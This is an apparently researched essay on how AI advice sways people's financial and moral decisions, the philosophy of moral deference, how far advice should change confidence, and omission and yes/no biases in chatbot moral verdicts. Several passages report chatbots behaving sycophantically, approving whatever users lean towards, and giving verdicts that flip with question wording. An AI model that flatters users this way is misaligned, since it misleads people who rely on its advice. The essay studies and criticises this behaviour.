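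Those participants, however, were observing a court case and had nothing at stake. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested whether the result holds when people's own money is involved. They ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, according to Antipov (2026) in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Most participants said beforehand that they preferred financial advice from a human. They then chose how much to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could revise the amount before winning or losing real money. AI advice moved their decisions about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human advisor but were no less influenced by the AI's recommendations.

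*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) gives more detail on two investment experiments that are probably the first two of the three. One had 138 participants who invested over 32 rounds, and the other had 578 who invested over 26. In the smaller experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.43, and participants slightly preferred humans, averaging 56.8 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. Most people's attitudes were therefore too mild to affect their decisions much, but those with strong preferences did give more weight to advice from the source they preferred.

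The task was financial, which limits what it can show about moral advice. An investor can treat a recommendation as a prediction about money, and Aydin and Malle's participants mostly doubted AI's moral qualities rather than its competence. Those qualities matter more in decisions such as whether to put a parent in a care home. Still, Landes and colleagues found the same gap between people's attitudes toward AI advisors and the advisors' influence on them in everyday moral dilemmas.

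In forecasting too, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports that people's preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used it. *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes a study in which 3,600 US participants preferred human expertise to AI when responding to stock market forecasts.

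### Why attitude and influence come apart

Aydin and Malle suggest that people weigh an argument's content and react to its source through separate mental processes, so they can accept an argument even if they dislike the advisor. If this is right, trust should matter more when the advice gives no reasons or when the reader is too rushed to follow the argument.

Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports a finding that fits that prediction. People had to tell real faces from synthetic ones, a task that leaves little room for argument. Among those who received AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse. The 2021 experiments by Krügel's team fit less well, because a verdict without supporting arguments shifted people's judgments even when it came from the algorithm modelled on convicted criminals.

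Musso and Kappes offer another explanation, which is that people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of the particular advice. Someone might resent what AI is doing to their profession and still find its suggestion sensible. If they are right, general hostility would do little to reduce the advice's influence, but a specific reason to doubt the advice should reduce it a good deal.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a reason to distrust a chatbot. Their participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was no weaker when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisors whom the researchers paid to promote a fund were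 significantly less effective than the chatbot.

Warnings about political bias have failed too. In research covered by The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026), Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues warned participants that an AI was biased, but the participants' views on issues such as fracking still moved towards the AI's. These results count against the idea that disliking an AI fails to protect people only when the dislike is irrelevant to its advice. They are easier to explain if people don't notice the influence as it happens and so can't correct for it. In that case, a warning should work only if it helps people spot the specific claim or omission that is misleading them.

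The gap may also come partly from how researchers ask about preferences. A person who rates their trust in a human advisor at seven out of ten and in an AI at six will choose the human every time, but has good reason to listen to either. If so, the human should have more influence when the two disagree, and questions about the AI alone should predict its influence better than a ranking does. Aydin and Malle's results don't support the first prediction, since their participants heard opposing arguments from both advisors and the human had no advantage. Musso's work supports the second, finding that people's intention to take a source's advice was a better predictor of how much they used it than their preference between the two sources.

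Distrust may have its main effect earlier, when people decide whether to consult an AI. Experiments that assign advisors at random cannot detect this, because participants receive the advice whether or not they would have asked. If so, sceptics will ask AI for advice less often but be as open to it as other people when they receive it anyway, for example when a friend forwards a chatbot's answer. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* reports a parallel from a randomised trial of algorithmic advice on prescription drug insurance. The consumers whom the researchers expected to respond most were less likely to seek the advice.

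Embarrassment, as well as trust, can affect whom people consult. In research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, participants consistently rated human advisors as more competent than AI ones, but embarrassment can stop people from admitting a mistake to a knowledgeable person. Someone ashamed of what they have done may therefore consult an AI even if they trust it less.

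## Deferring to an advisor versus being convinced by reasons

If trust in an AI advisor barely predicts how far people follow it, something else must be influencing them. The advisor's arguments might persuade them regardless of who made those arguments, or they might follow a recommendation simply because the advisor gave it. Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever settle a moral question on someone else's word, and two recent sets of experiments tested whether chatbot users do.

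### Four ways of following the same advice

Suppose a woman has agreed to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200 and then finds that she could get $300 for it online. She leans towards the online sale. After talking to a chatbot, she sells the laptop to her uncle. She could have reached that decision in at least four ways:

| | What happens | If she learns that the chatbot picks its verdicts at random |
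|---|---|---|
| Deference | She comes to believe that breaking the promise would be wrong, largely because the chatbot says so. | She loses her main ground for the belief. |
| Being convinced | The chatbot argues that promises are worthless if people drop them for any better offer, and she finds the argument sound. | She still has the argument. |
| Being reminded | The chatbot asks whether her uncle has ever done her a favour. She remembers that he has and draws her own conclusion. | She still has the memory. |
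| Complying | She still thinks the online sale would be fine but does as the chatbot says to be done with the matter. | She regrets losing $100. |

Moral deference is adopting a moral view largely because an advisor holds it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference by what sustains a belief as well as what first prompts it. If a woman accepts a chatbot's advice about a promise on Monday and has worked out by Friday why the promise matters, she has stopped deferring. Howell calls compliance "active deference" but mainly discusses deference in belief.

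Deference can also be partial. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* defines deference as believing something merely because you discover that someone else believes it. By that definition, anyone who is also moved by an argument is not deferring at all. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, use a looser definition that counts people as deferring if they give the advisor's word considerable weight alongside other reasons. The woman would defer partially if the argument about promises left her undecided and the chatbot's endorsement then settled the question. The looser definition suits experiments better, because people usually shift their views only partly toward the advice they receive.

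The subject on which a person defers also matters. The woman might take the chatbot's word on a fact, such as whether online buyers tend to pull out. She might ask which of two values she already holds, keeping promises or saving money, should take priority in this case. Or she might ask whether promises matter at all and adopt a value she did not have before. Howell finds deference mostly harmless when it concerns facts, somewhat troubling when it concerns how to apply one's own values, and most troubling when it concerns basic values.

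### What critics say deference costs

The philosophical debate usually concerns an ordinary adult with a reliable advisor. Critics of deference allow exceptions. Howell, for example, accepts that young children have to defer and that anyone should defer in an emergency when inaction would have dire consequences.

Outside such cases, deference is puzzling, and *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath on why. If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer. Yet many people find it odd when someone thinks eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so.

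Alison Hills explains the oddity by what the person fails to understand. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, and Howell both discuss this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Taking someone's word can tell a person what is right, but not why.
2. Understanding why matters, both for judging new cases and for deserving full credit for doing the right thing.
3. So adults who can think about a moral question themselves have strong reasons not to settle it by deference.

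Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also reason from the explanation to the verdict and back, including in similar cases. If the woman understands why she should keep her promise, she can work out what she owes her uncle if he has since bought another laptop, whereas with only the chatbot's verdict she would have to ask again.

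Sliwa's objection to the first premise is that an advisor can also explain why an action is wrong, for example because it is cruel. This limits the premise more than it refutes it, since a person can repeat "because it is cruel" without being able to recognise cruelty elsewhere. Sliwa also challenges Hills' list of abilities in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, which defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong and argues that Hills leaves out what people learn from their own experience.

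The second premise depends partly on a view about moral credit. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that Hills and McGrath both hold that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. On this view, an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Howell replies with an example of two people who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. One tells the truth because the priest said so, and the other because lying is wrong. The second person acts for the right reason, even though the belief came from someone else.

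The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that taking someone's word provides knowledge at best, but points out that this makes it less than ideal, not bad. Ignoring a reliable advisor doesn't produce understanding, so if the woman can't work out the answer herself, she will end up with neither understanding nor knowledge.

Howell thinks the deeper problem with deference concerns virtue. A generous person has correct beliefs about when to give, but also the feelings, motives and intuitions that go with generosity. An advisor can supply the belief without the rest. Howell gives the example of Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it but cannot explain her actions well. He thinks she has an admirable quality that people who defer blindly are likely to lack, which is hard to explain if only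 understanding matters. According to Landes and colleagues, Roger Crisp also holds that deference is unvirtuous, and other critics object that it is inauthentic because the resulting conviction does not express the person's own moral character.

### Why refusing to defer can wrong others

Defenders of deference start with the people whom a mistake would harm. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues from a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong:

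1. Other things being equal, people must minimise the risk that they will wrong someone.
2. Sometimes another person is more likely to judge a moral question correctly.
3. In such cases, relying on one's own judgment exposes others to a greater risk.
4. So deference is sometimes permissible, admirable and even required.

Suppose that the woman judges questions like the one about the laptop correctly 70% of the time and her advisor 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the advisor is right about 79% of the time. If she followed her own view, she would accept nearly four times the risk of wronging her uncle to make up her own mind.

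Sliwa argues that people already rely on moral advice without anyone objecting. A couple might ask a friend whether it is fair to request more wedding money from the richer set of parents. They have good reason to trust the friend over themselves, because the friend does not stand to gain from the answer and may be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Thinking further after receiving the advice could make matters worse, because the couple could be swayed by self-interest again. The woman with the laptop is in a similar position, since one answer is worth $100 to her.

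Sliwa argues that something other than deference explains the disturbing cases. If a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, it is disturbing that he needs to ask. Deferring about the ethics of eating meat is a problem because the question is controversial, and another equally trustworthy friend might have given the opposite answer. Sliwa compares this to trusting one art expert about a disputed Monet when other experts think it is a fake. In other cases, people ask for advice so that they can blame the advisor later.

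The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Howell criticises the state of the person who defers, not the act of deferring, and accepts that people may almost always do best to defer when finding the answer themselves would be burdensome. Enoch agrees that deference seems "fishy", and attributes this to the emotions connected with moral judgment. People should care about the particular person they might hurt, but someone who has only heard that an action is wrong may care only about avoiding wrongdoing. Hills' stronger claim, that adults have strong reasons not to defer, does conflict with Enoch's. Resolving that conflict depends on how much more reliable the advisor is and how much harm a mistake would do.

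### What changes when the advisor is an AI

Howell's main example is Google Morals, an imaginary app that answers any moral question. Howell argues that relying on it would be less than ideal even if people knew it was reliable, because they would still lack the understanding and feelings that normally go with a moral belief. The critics' premises therefore apply unchanged to AI advice. The defenders' case is less secure, because it requires that the advisor be more reliable than the user and that the user have reason to think so.

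*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) describes research by two groups that bears on both requirements. One found that language models tend to affirm both sides of moral conflicts, and the other found that different models often disagree about everyday dilemmas. If the answer depends on which chatbot the woman opens, she faces the problem Sliwa identified with asking one friend about eating meat. Disagreement among chatbots doesn't show that they are less reliable than she is, but she needs a reason to believe hers is more reliable.

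Sycophancy weakens the argument from bias. If a chatbot tends to approve of whatever its user is inclined to do, as most of the chatbot advisors in the donation experiment did, its advice will reflect the user's self-interest. This is true even though the chatbot has no use for the extra $100 and so might seem as impartial as the wedding couple's friend.

A more fundamental objection is that language models are indifferent to truth. Landes and colleagues endorse this claim, citing *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), which uses "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A model generates statistically likely text, so its statement that breaking a promise is wrong does not come from any commitment to honesty or to the people affected. Landes and colleagues conclude that deferring to such an advisor is particularly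 inappropriate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that good answers to moral questions don't show that a model has moral understanding or concern.

One reply is that an advisor can be reliable without caring about truth. People reasonably believe a thermometer's readings, for example. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes functional criteria for artificial moral agents, which assess how they perform instead of what goes on inside them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* argues that people can treat an AI as a source of testimony without ascribing human traits to it. Enoch's argument is compatible with both because it requires only that the advisor be more likely to be right.

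One weakness of the comparison is that people can check a thermometer against a known temperature, but McGrath argues that they have no comparable way to check moral judgments, because they can assess someone else's answers only by using their own moral reasoning. Sliwa responds that the same problem would stop people from checking their own moral judgments, and that they can check an advisor by asking related questions and seeing whether the answers are reasonable.

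That method works well for human advisors, who usually have fairly stable moral outlooks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If so, the method is less informative about a chatbot. For example, ChatGPT gave opposite answers about sacrificing one person to save five, although those answers date from 2022.

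The description of models as producers of likely text is also incomplete, because developers train them further on human feedback. *Recognition Without Authorization* identifies this training as a plausible cause of models' tendency to validate users, hedge and avoid harm. The training steers a model's advice toward answers people approve of, but people can approve of an answer for many reasons besides its truth.

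The source of moral advice matters less if people are convinced by reasons. As Landes and colleagues point out, a good argument remains good even if its source does not care about truth, since readers can assess it for themselves. But readers can't always assess the facts in it. One argument in their experiments was that the uncle would likely understand if the seller took the higher offer. A participant who accepted this was taking the AI's word for how the uncle would react.

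### Everyday dilemmas with good, bad and missing reasons

Landes and colleagues ran three studies with UK participants to test whether people defer to AI moral advice or are convinced by it. In the first, 189 people considered six everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop. For each dilemma, they read four sentences of advice favoring either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then marked on a 100-point scale what the person in the dilemma should do.

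Participants who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers. The gap between the two kinds of advice was about 13 points under one label and 15 under the other, although participants rated the human as more reliable. The difference between the labels was far from significant, but the study was small and could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

The second study tested whether an AI's track record affects its influence. The 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to give either useful advice or useless advice that looked useful. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. Finally, participants read advice on their original dilemma and judged it again. They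 believed AdviceAI had just written this advice, but it came from the first study.

Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points. This figure appears to count movement in either direction, so it overstates how far people moved towards the advice. The statistical model implies the following average shifts towards it:

| Advice on the dilemma | After sensible earlier advice | After absurd earlier advice |
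|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 17.6 points | 17.6 points |
| Altruistic | 6.2 points | 11.5 points |

Participants who saw the absurd advice rated the quality of AdviceAI's advice at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38.0 among those who saw sensible advice. Yet AdviceAI's final advice influenced them no less. People probably leaned towards the altruistic option from the start, which left them less room to move further that way, so the larger shifts after selfish advice don't show that it was more persuasive. The results may also overstate how much AI advice influences people in general, because the researchers chose the two dilemmas from those in which it had already shifted answers in the first study.

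These results count against one form of deference, in which people follow an advisor because it has earned their trust. Participants may instead have found the arguments convincing, or they may have accepted the recommendation because this particular advice looked reasonable.

The third study was meant to separate these explanations. All 663 participants used the sensible version of AdviceAI, and all received selfish advice on the laptop or the car. The researchers randomly gave them one of three versions:

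- **Good reasons.** The text from the earlier studies argued, for example, that the seller could use the extra $100 for education or a future upgrade.
- **No reasons.** A recommendation to sell for more money came with a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which made the text about as long as the others.
- **Absurd reasons.** The text claimed that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

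The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Judging by the reported averages, the version with good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two was not significant. Absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points away from the selfish option.

Landes and colleagues conclude that users glance at a reply for signs that something is wrong and, if they find none, defer to its recommendation. The researchers call this rule of thumb "seems good enough" and compare it to checking that computer code or a routine email looks all right before using it. They worry that people who treat moral advice this way will not develop their own moral understanding, and may even lose skill at moral judgment.

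The rule explains why absurd reasons would make advice ineffective, but not why they would push people in the opposite direction. Perhaps participants took the absurd arguments as a sign that no better ones were available. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the reversal and advise interpreting it cautiously.

### Bare advice and the escape from a dilemma

Krügel and colleagues reached a similar result with the footbridge case in 2025. The 43-point gap came from advice with supporting arguments, but they also tested versions in which ChatGPT gave only a recommendation. Participants followed the recommendation just as readily without arguments. The gap was slightly but not significantly larger without arguments when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, and arguments made no detectable difference to the gap when it was attributed to the "moral advisor" either.

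As in their 2021 experiments, Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy escape from a dilemma by relieving them of a painful choice. People may then look for reasons to justify the answer they have already adopted. The published version of the study, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might offer" such an escape. Because the effect was the same for the human advisor, the paper concludes that chatbots worsen the problem by being so easy to consult, rather than create it.

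If people follow advice to escape a painful choice, advice should have more influence when the choice is more painful, but the experiment used only one dilemma and could not test this. The results of Landes and colleagues suggest that escape is at most part of the explanation, because a recommendation without reasons influenced people even when they were deciding who should get a used laptop, which is unlikely to be painful. Saving effort would explain the influence in both dilemmas. Wolff also suggests that people use AI advice to save effort, and found that those who considered it helpful were more likely to revise their decisions. But people can find advice helpful either because it spares them from thinking or because it contains a good argument.

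### Do people defer if reasons add nothing?

Because adding reasons had only a weak effect, both teams infer that people were responding to the recommendation itself. But participants may have supplied the reasons themselves. Almost anyone can see that pushing the man would save five lives and that it would also use him as a tool. A recommendation may prompt people to think of the consideration that supports it and give it more weight, in which case they would be acting on a reason it reminded them of rather than deferring to the advisor.

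In the laptop study, the version of the advice without reasons told participants to choose the option "where you sell the laptop for more money", which already names the main reason for choosing it. The longer version mostly elaborated on that reason, so participants may have gained little from reading the extra text.

Researchers could test this by telling participants afterwards that a computer had chosen the recommendation at random, and asking for their judgment again. People who had deferred should move back towards their first answer, while those who had thought of a reason should not. Neither team ran this test. Another test would use dilemmas in which the important consideration is hard to think of, so that a recommendation given without reasons could not easily bring it to mind.

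Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. In the second and third studies by Landes and colleagues, participants answered a question, received advice on it and answered it again, which could have suggested that they were supposed to change their answer. Someone who moved the slider for that reason would be complying, whether or not the advice included an argument. Absurd advice could have suggested instead that the researchers expected people to reject it. This explanation fits the footbridge experiment less well, because participants judged the case only once.

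Arguments might also add little if moral judgment is mostly intuitive. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which reasoned persuasion without emotional force often failed to change moral views. If so, the arguments may have had little effect because they lacked emotional force. But this cannot explain why recommendations without arguments worked, so deference may still have played a part.

The studies may also have been too small to detect the effect of reasons. The statistics for the third laptop study imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 7 points for the extra shift from good reasons. The recommendation alone moved people by 6.9 points, so the reasons might have added nothing or doubled its effect. If the participants in the footbridge experiment were evenly divided among its eight conditions, arguments could have changed ChatGPT's influence by more than ten percentage points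 without the difference being statistically significant.

Finally, the "good" reasons in the laptop study may have been weak. Participants in the first study had rated the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice, and the third study used only selfish advice. It therefore tested whether people preferred weak arguments to none. A version with altruistic advice would test the effect of reasons more fairly, if the researchers chose dilemmas in which most people initially favoured the selfish option.

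## What counts as relying too much or too little

Over-reliance is following advice when the evidence available to the person did not warrant it, and under-reliance is discounting advice when that evidence did warrant following it. Following a recommendation that comes without good reasons is not always a mistake. If a chatbot judges questions about promises better than the person asking, that person may do well to take its word. To detect over-reliance or under-reliance, researchers need some idea of how good the advice was. On moral questions they often have none, because people disagree about the right answer.

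### Questions with a known answer

Researchers who study reliance on AI usually choose questions with a known answer, such as whether a photograph shows a real face. They can then define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a finer scheme for people whose first answer differs from the AI's:

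| | The person switches to the AI's answer | The person keeps their own |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, advice wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| First answer wrong, advice right | Correct reliance on AI | Incorrect self-reliance |

This scheme scores people by how things turned out, regardless of the evidence they had. If someone knows that an advisor is right 95% of the time, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, but the scheme counts those cases as over-reliance.

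The scheme also leaves out everyone whose first answer matched the advice. Suppose the woman wants to break her promise to her uncle, the chatbot approves, and she goes ahead. If breaking the promise is wrong, she has acted on bad advice, but she isn't in the table because she never switched. A sycophantic chatbot would often produce this situation.

### Substitutes for an agreed answer

Some researchers avoid the problem of moral disagreement by using advice that nobody could have good grounds to follow. Random advice is the clearest example, and experimenters have used it for decisions about whether to fire on simulated targets. But participants who don't know the advice is random may reasonably assume that the experimenters provided an advisor for a purpose. Even those who do know may use the advice to break a tie, or may think of a good reason because of it.

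Testing reliance with obviously bad advice has a different weakness. When Landes and colleagues gave people absurd reasons for selling a laptop to the higher bidder, the advice backfired. People can evidently notice nonsense, but they may still accept a fluent argument with a false premise, which is the more realistic danger.

When an advisor gives contradictory advice, at least one answer is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. ChatGPT, for example, gave opposite answers about sacrificing one person to save five. Because each user sees only one answer and may have no reason to suspect that the other exists, contradictions are better evidence of a poor advisor than of a careless user.

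*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a test of AI models. Each dilemma has two versions with the same possible outcomes but different defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the model must say whether the driver should tell the friend to proceed. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects, and the model must say whether the driver should stop the friend. If the model answers "no" both times, the deer is left to suffer in the first version and killed in the second.

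Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, a preference for inaction whatever the outcome. But two "no" answers can be coherent, since someone might think it wrong to order a killing and also wrong to interfere with a friend who has decided on one. Answering "no" twice is harder to defend in another of their examples, about a person who has promised to repay a relative. There it means not starting the repayment but also not cancelling a transfer that is already scheduled, although the promise is the same in both cases. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* raises the more general objection that people must decide which biases are bad before removing them, since many mental shortcuts serve people well.

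A legal rule provides a firmer standard. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so researchers can label simulated targets and count it as an error when someone follows advice to fire on a civilian. But most requests for moral advice concern choices that the law leaves open, such as whether the son should give up his job to care for his father. Laws also differ between countries in ways that morality presumably does not. Assisted dying is lawful in some places and a crime in others, but few people would say that the same advice about it is right in one place and wrong in another.

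Expert agreement covers more questions than the law does, but experts agree least on the hard ones. Lee and colleagues had an AI model answer 657 difficult scenarios from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories. In 218 of them, at least two of the theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Real philosophers might divide differently from these simulated ones.

Some researchers use agreement among ordinary people instead. This standard suits cases where the person asking has something to gain, because others may see a wrong that this person misses. It also builds in the norms of whichever group the researchers ask.

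One standard counts advice as good if it brings people closer to what they would think after learning the facts and reflecting on their values. This avoids imposing anyone else's norms, but researchers have to find out what each person would conclude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain. The participants then read replies from three AI advisors to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The researchers treated the option linked to a participant's higher-scoring value as the one their values favoured.

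One advisor recommended that option for reasons the participant shared, and another recommended it because of the competing value. The third appealed to the participant's own value but recommended the opposite. For example, it might tell a parent who puts family first that the extra money from a promotion would help to care for the children. Participants said they would ask the third advisor 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

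These choices don't show that participants would have followed the advice, since people may consult an advisor to hear the other side. But the design depends on one value being able to support either decision, so knowing someone's values isn't enough to tell which advice they should follow. Asking people again later doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbots in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues still influenced answers after two weeks, so a person's later view may be a product of the advice. If researchers use the person's present view as the standard instead, a chatbot that agrees with everyone will get a perfect score.

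### How far advice should change someone's mind

Another approach is to ask whether a person's confidence changed by the right amount. That amount depends on how reliable the advisor generally is, so researchers don't need the correct answer to the particular question.

Suppose the son is 70% sure that a care home is the right choice. He consults an advisor who forms an independent opinion and is right 80% of the time, and the advisor disagrees with him. Of 100 people in his position, 70 would be right, and the advisor would mistakenly disagree with 20% of them, or 14. The other 30 would be wrong, and the advisor would correctly disagree with 80% of them, or 24. The advisor would therefore disagree with 38 people, 14 of whom would be right, so the son's confidence should fall to 14/38, or about 37%.

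The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to state in odds:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of this advice if the view is right / chance of this advice if the view is wrong)**

The son starts with odds of 70 to 30. Multiplying them by 20/80 gives 7 to 12, again about 37%. If he stays at 70%, he is relying on the advisor too little, and if he drops to 10%, he is relying on it too much. At 70% confidence, he should consider the other option more likely to be right only if the advisor is right more than 70% of the time.

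The same rule gives these results for other advisors:

| Advisor | Advice | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and right 80% of the time | Disagrees | 70% | 37% |
| Answers at random | Disagrees | 70% | 70% |
| Approves 95% of right plans and 80% of wrong ones | Approves | 60% | 64% |
| Approves 95% of right plans and 80% of wrong ones | Objects | 60% | 27% |

Random disagreement is equally likely whether the person is right or wrong, so it shouldn't change their confidence. A sycophantic advisor approves of most plans, so its approval should change confidence only slightly. Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure of their plans, and 60 of the plans are right. If the advisor approves of 57 right plans and 32 wrong ones, its approval should raise a person's confidence only to 57/89, or 64%. It objects to the other 3 right plans and 8 wrong ones, so an objection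 should lower a person's confidence much more, to 3/11, or 27%.

In the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, ChatGPT argued against whichever side a participant had taken. Its disagreement therefore carried no information about which side was right, and participants who understood the set-up had no reason to treat it as evidence. Only the arguments could have given them a reason to switch. But less confident participants switched more often, as they should if the advice had some value.

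In the track-record experiment by Landes and colleagues, people who had just seen an AI recommend interpretive dance followed its next piece of advice as readily as people who had seen it give sensible advice. If they were treating the AI's recommendation as evidence, the first group must have relied on it too much or the second too little, because the same recommendation should count for less when it comes from a worse advisor. Both groups could have been right to follow the advice equally only if they judged the arguments on their merits alone.

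Real cases seldom meet the assumptions behind this calculation. The advisor's errors must be independent of the person's, which is doubtful if the son has already told the chatbot which option he prefers. Suppose he then asks a second chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time and also disagrees with him. His confidence should fall from 37% to 13% if its errors are independent of the first one's, but should stay at 37% if it only repeats what the first one learned from the same training data.

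He also has to know how reliable the advisor is, and nobody can measure how often a chatbot is right about care homes without knowing the right answers. The example therefore leaves most of the central difficulty unresolved, but it is still useful for comparisons that don't need an exact figure. For instance, an advisor's approval should count for less if it approves of nearly everything.

The calculation also assumes that one answer to the son's question is correct. An anti-realist, who denies that moral questions have answers independent of people's attitudes, can keep the arithmetic by replacing "right" with "what I would conclude if I knew the facts and thought it through". The son is then 70% confident that careful reflection would lead him to accept a care home, and 80% of the time the advisor correctly predicts what he would conclude on reflection.

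This restatement makes an advisor's reliability depend on the person it advises. If the same advisor predicts the son's sister's reflective conclusions only 55% of the time, its disagreement should lower her confidence from 70% to 66%. The restatement also implies that someone with cruel but settled values can rely without error on an advisor who shares them, which a realist would reject. And it assumes that reflection would lead to a single conclusion. If the son could end up on either side depending on which considerations he met first, his 70% confidence would not refer to a definite conclusion.

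### Biases towards inaction and towards "no"

Nobody can give a single figure for how often chatbots are right, but researchers have found patterns that make their advice less informative. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies. The first study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The 22 problems consisted of 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and whistleblowing, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good.

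In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. In the conflicts with self-interest, they seemed more altruistic than people, but only when altruism meant not changing course. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that when the altruistic option required action, the models chose it about half the time, much like people. When it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that one hates but that helps others, people still chose it about half the time, but the models chose it 99.25% of the time.

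Two other studies, with 474 and 491 people, also found a bias towards answering "no". The second adapted everyday conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers asked about doing something and about not doing it, so an advisor who answered "no" to one question should normally answer "yes" to the other. 404 Media reports that wording made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

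The last study traced both biases to the extra training, called fine-tuning, that turns a general language model into a chatbot. Dolan explains that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the biases, but the version without fine-tuning and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Much of the chatbot training relies on human feedback, and someone who rates one answer at a time can't tell that a different wording would have reversed it.

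Tests from 2026 show that the biases persist but vary widely. Lee and colleagues gave eight models their 218 contested scenarios and found omission bias in 6% to 55% of the scenarios, depending on the model. In each of the three model families they compared, the larger model showed less omission bias. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% to 11%. Five additional models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, ranged from 6% to 25%. These rates overstate how common the bias is in general, because the simulated philosophers disagreed on all of these scenarios. The first eight models averaged 30% on the contested scenarios but 17% on a random sample of all 657.

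A model with a low rate of omission bias can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest rates, at 6%, but in another 23% of scenarios it recommended intervening in both versions, which is just as inconsistent. Having the models state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average but made this opposite error more common. When the models instead gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, omission bias increased.

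In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, using 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The form of the question affected answers to some degree in all 23. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning endorsed the same course of action about 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant answering "yes". An answer that depends so heavily on wording carries almost no information, so it should influence a user barely more than the random advisor's answer would.

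The usual tests can miss biases in a model's verdicts. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared nearly unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but labelling the options A and B revealed a strong preference for affirmative verdicts. Reasoning before answering reduced the largest distortions but did not reliably remove the rest.

People who chat with an AI rarely demand a one-word answer, and this may protect them. When Huang let the models describe their decisions in their own words, two other models agreed on how to classify 99.3% of them, and the decisions closely matched the models' numerical ratings. But Huang's free-text question presented two courses of action neutrally. A son who asks "Would it be wrong to put my father in a home?" is asking a yes-or-no question, even if the reply runs to several paragraphs.

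### Chatbots that take the user's side

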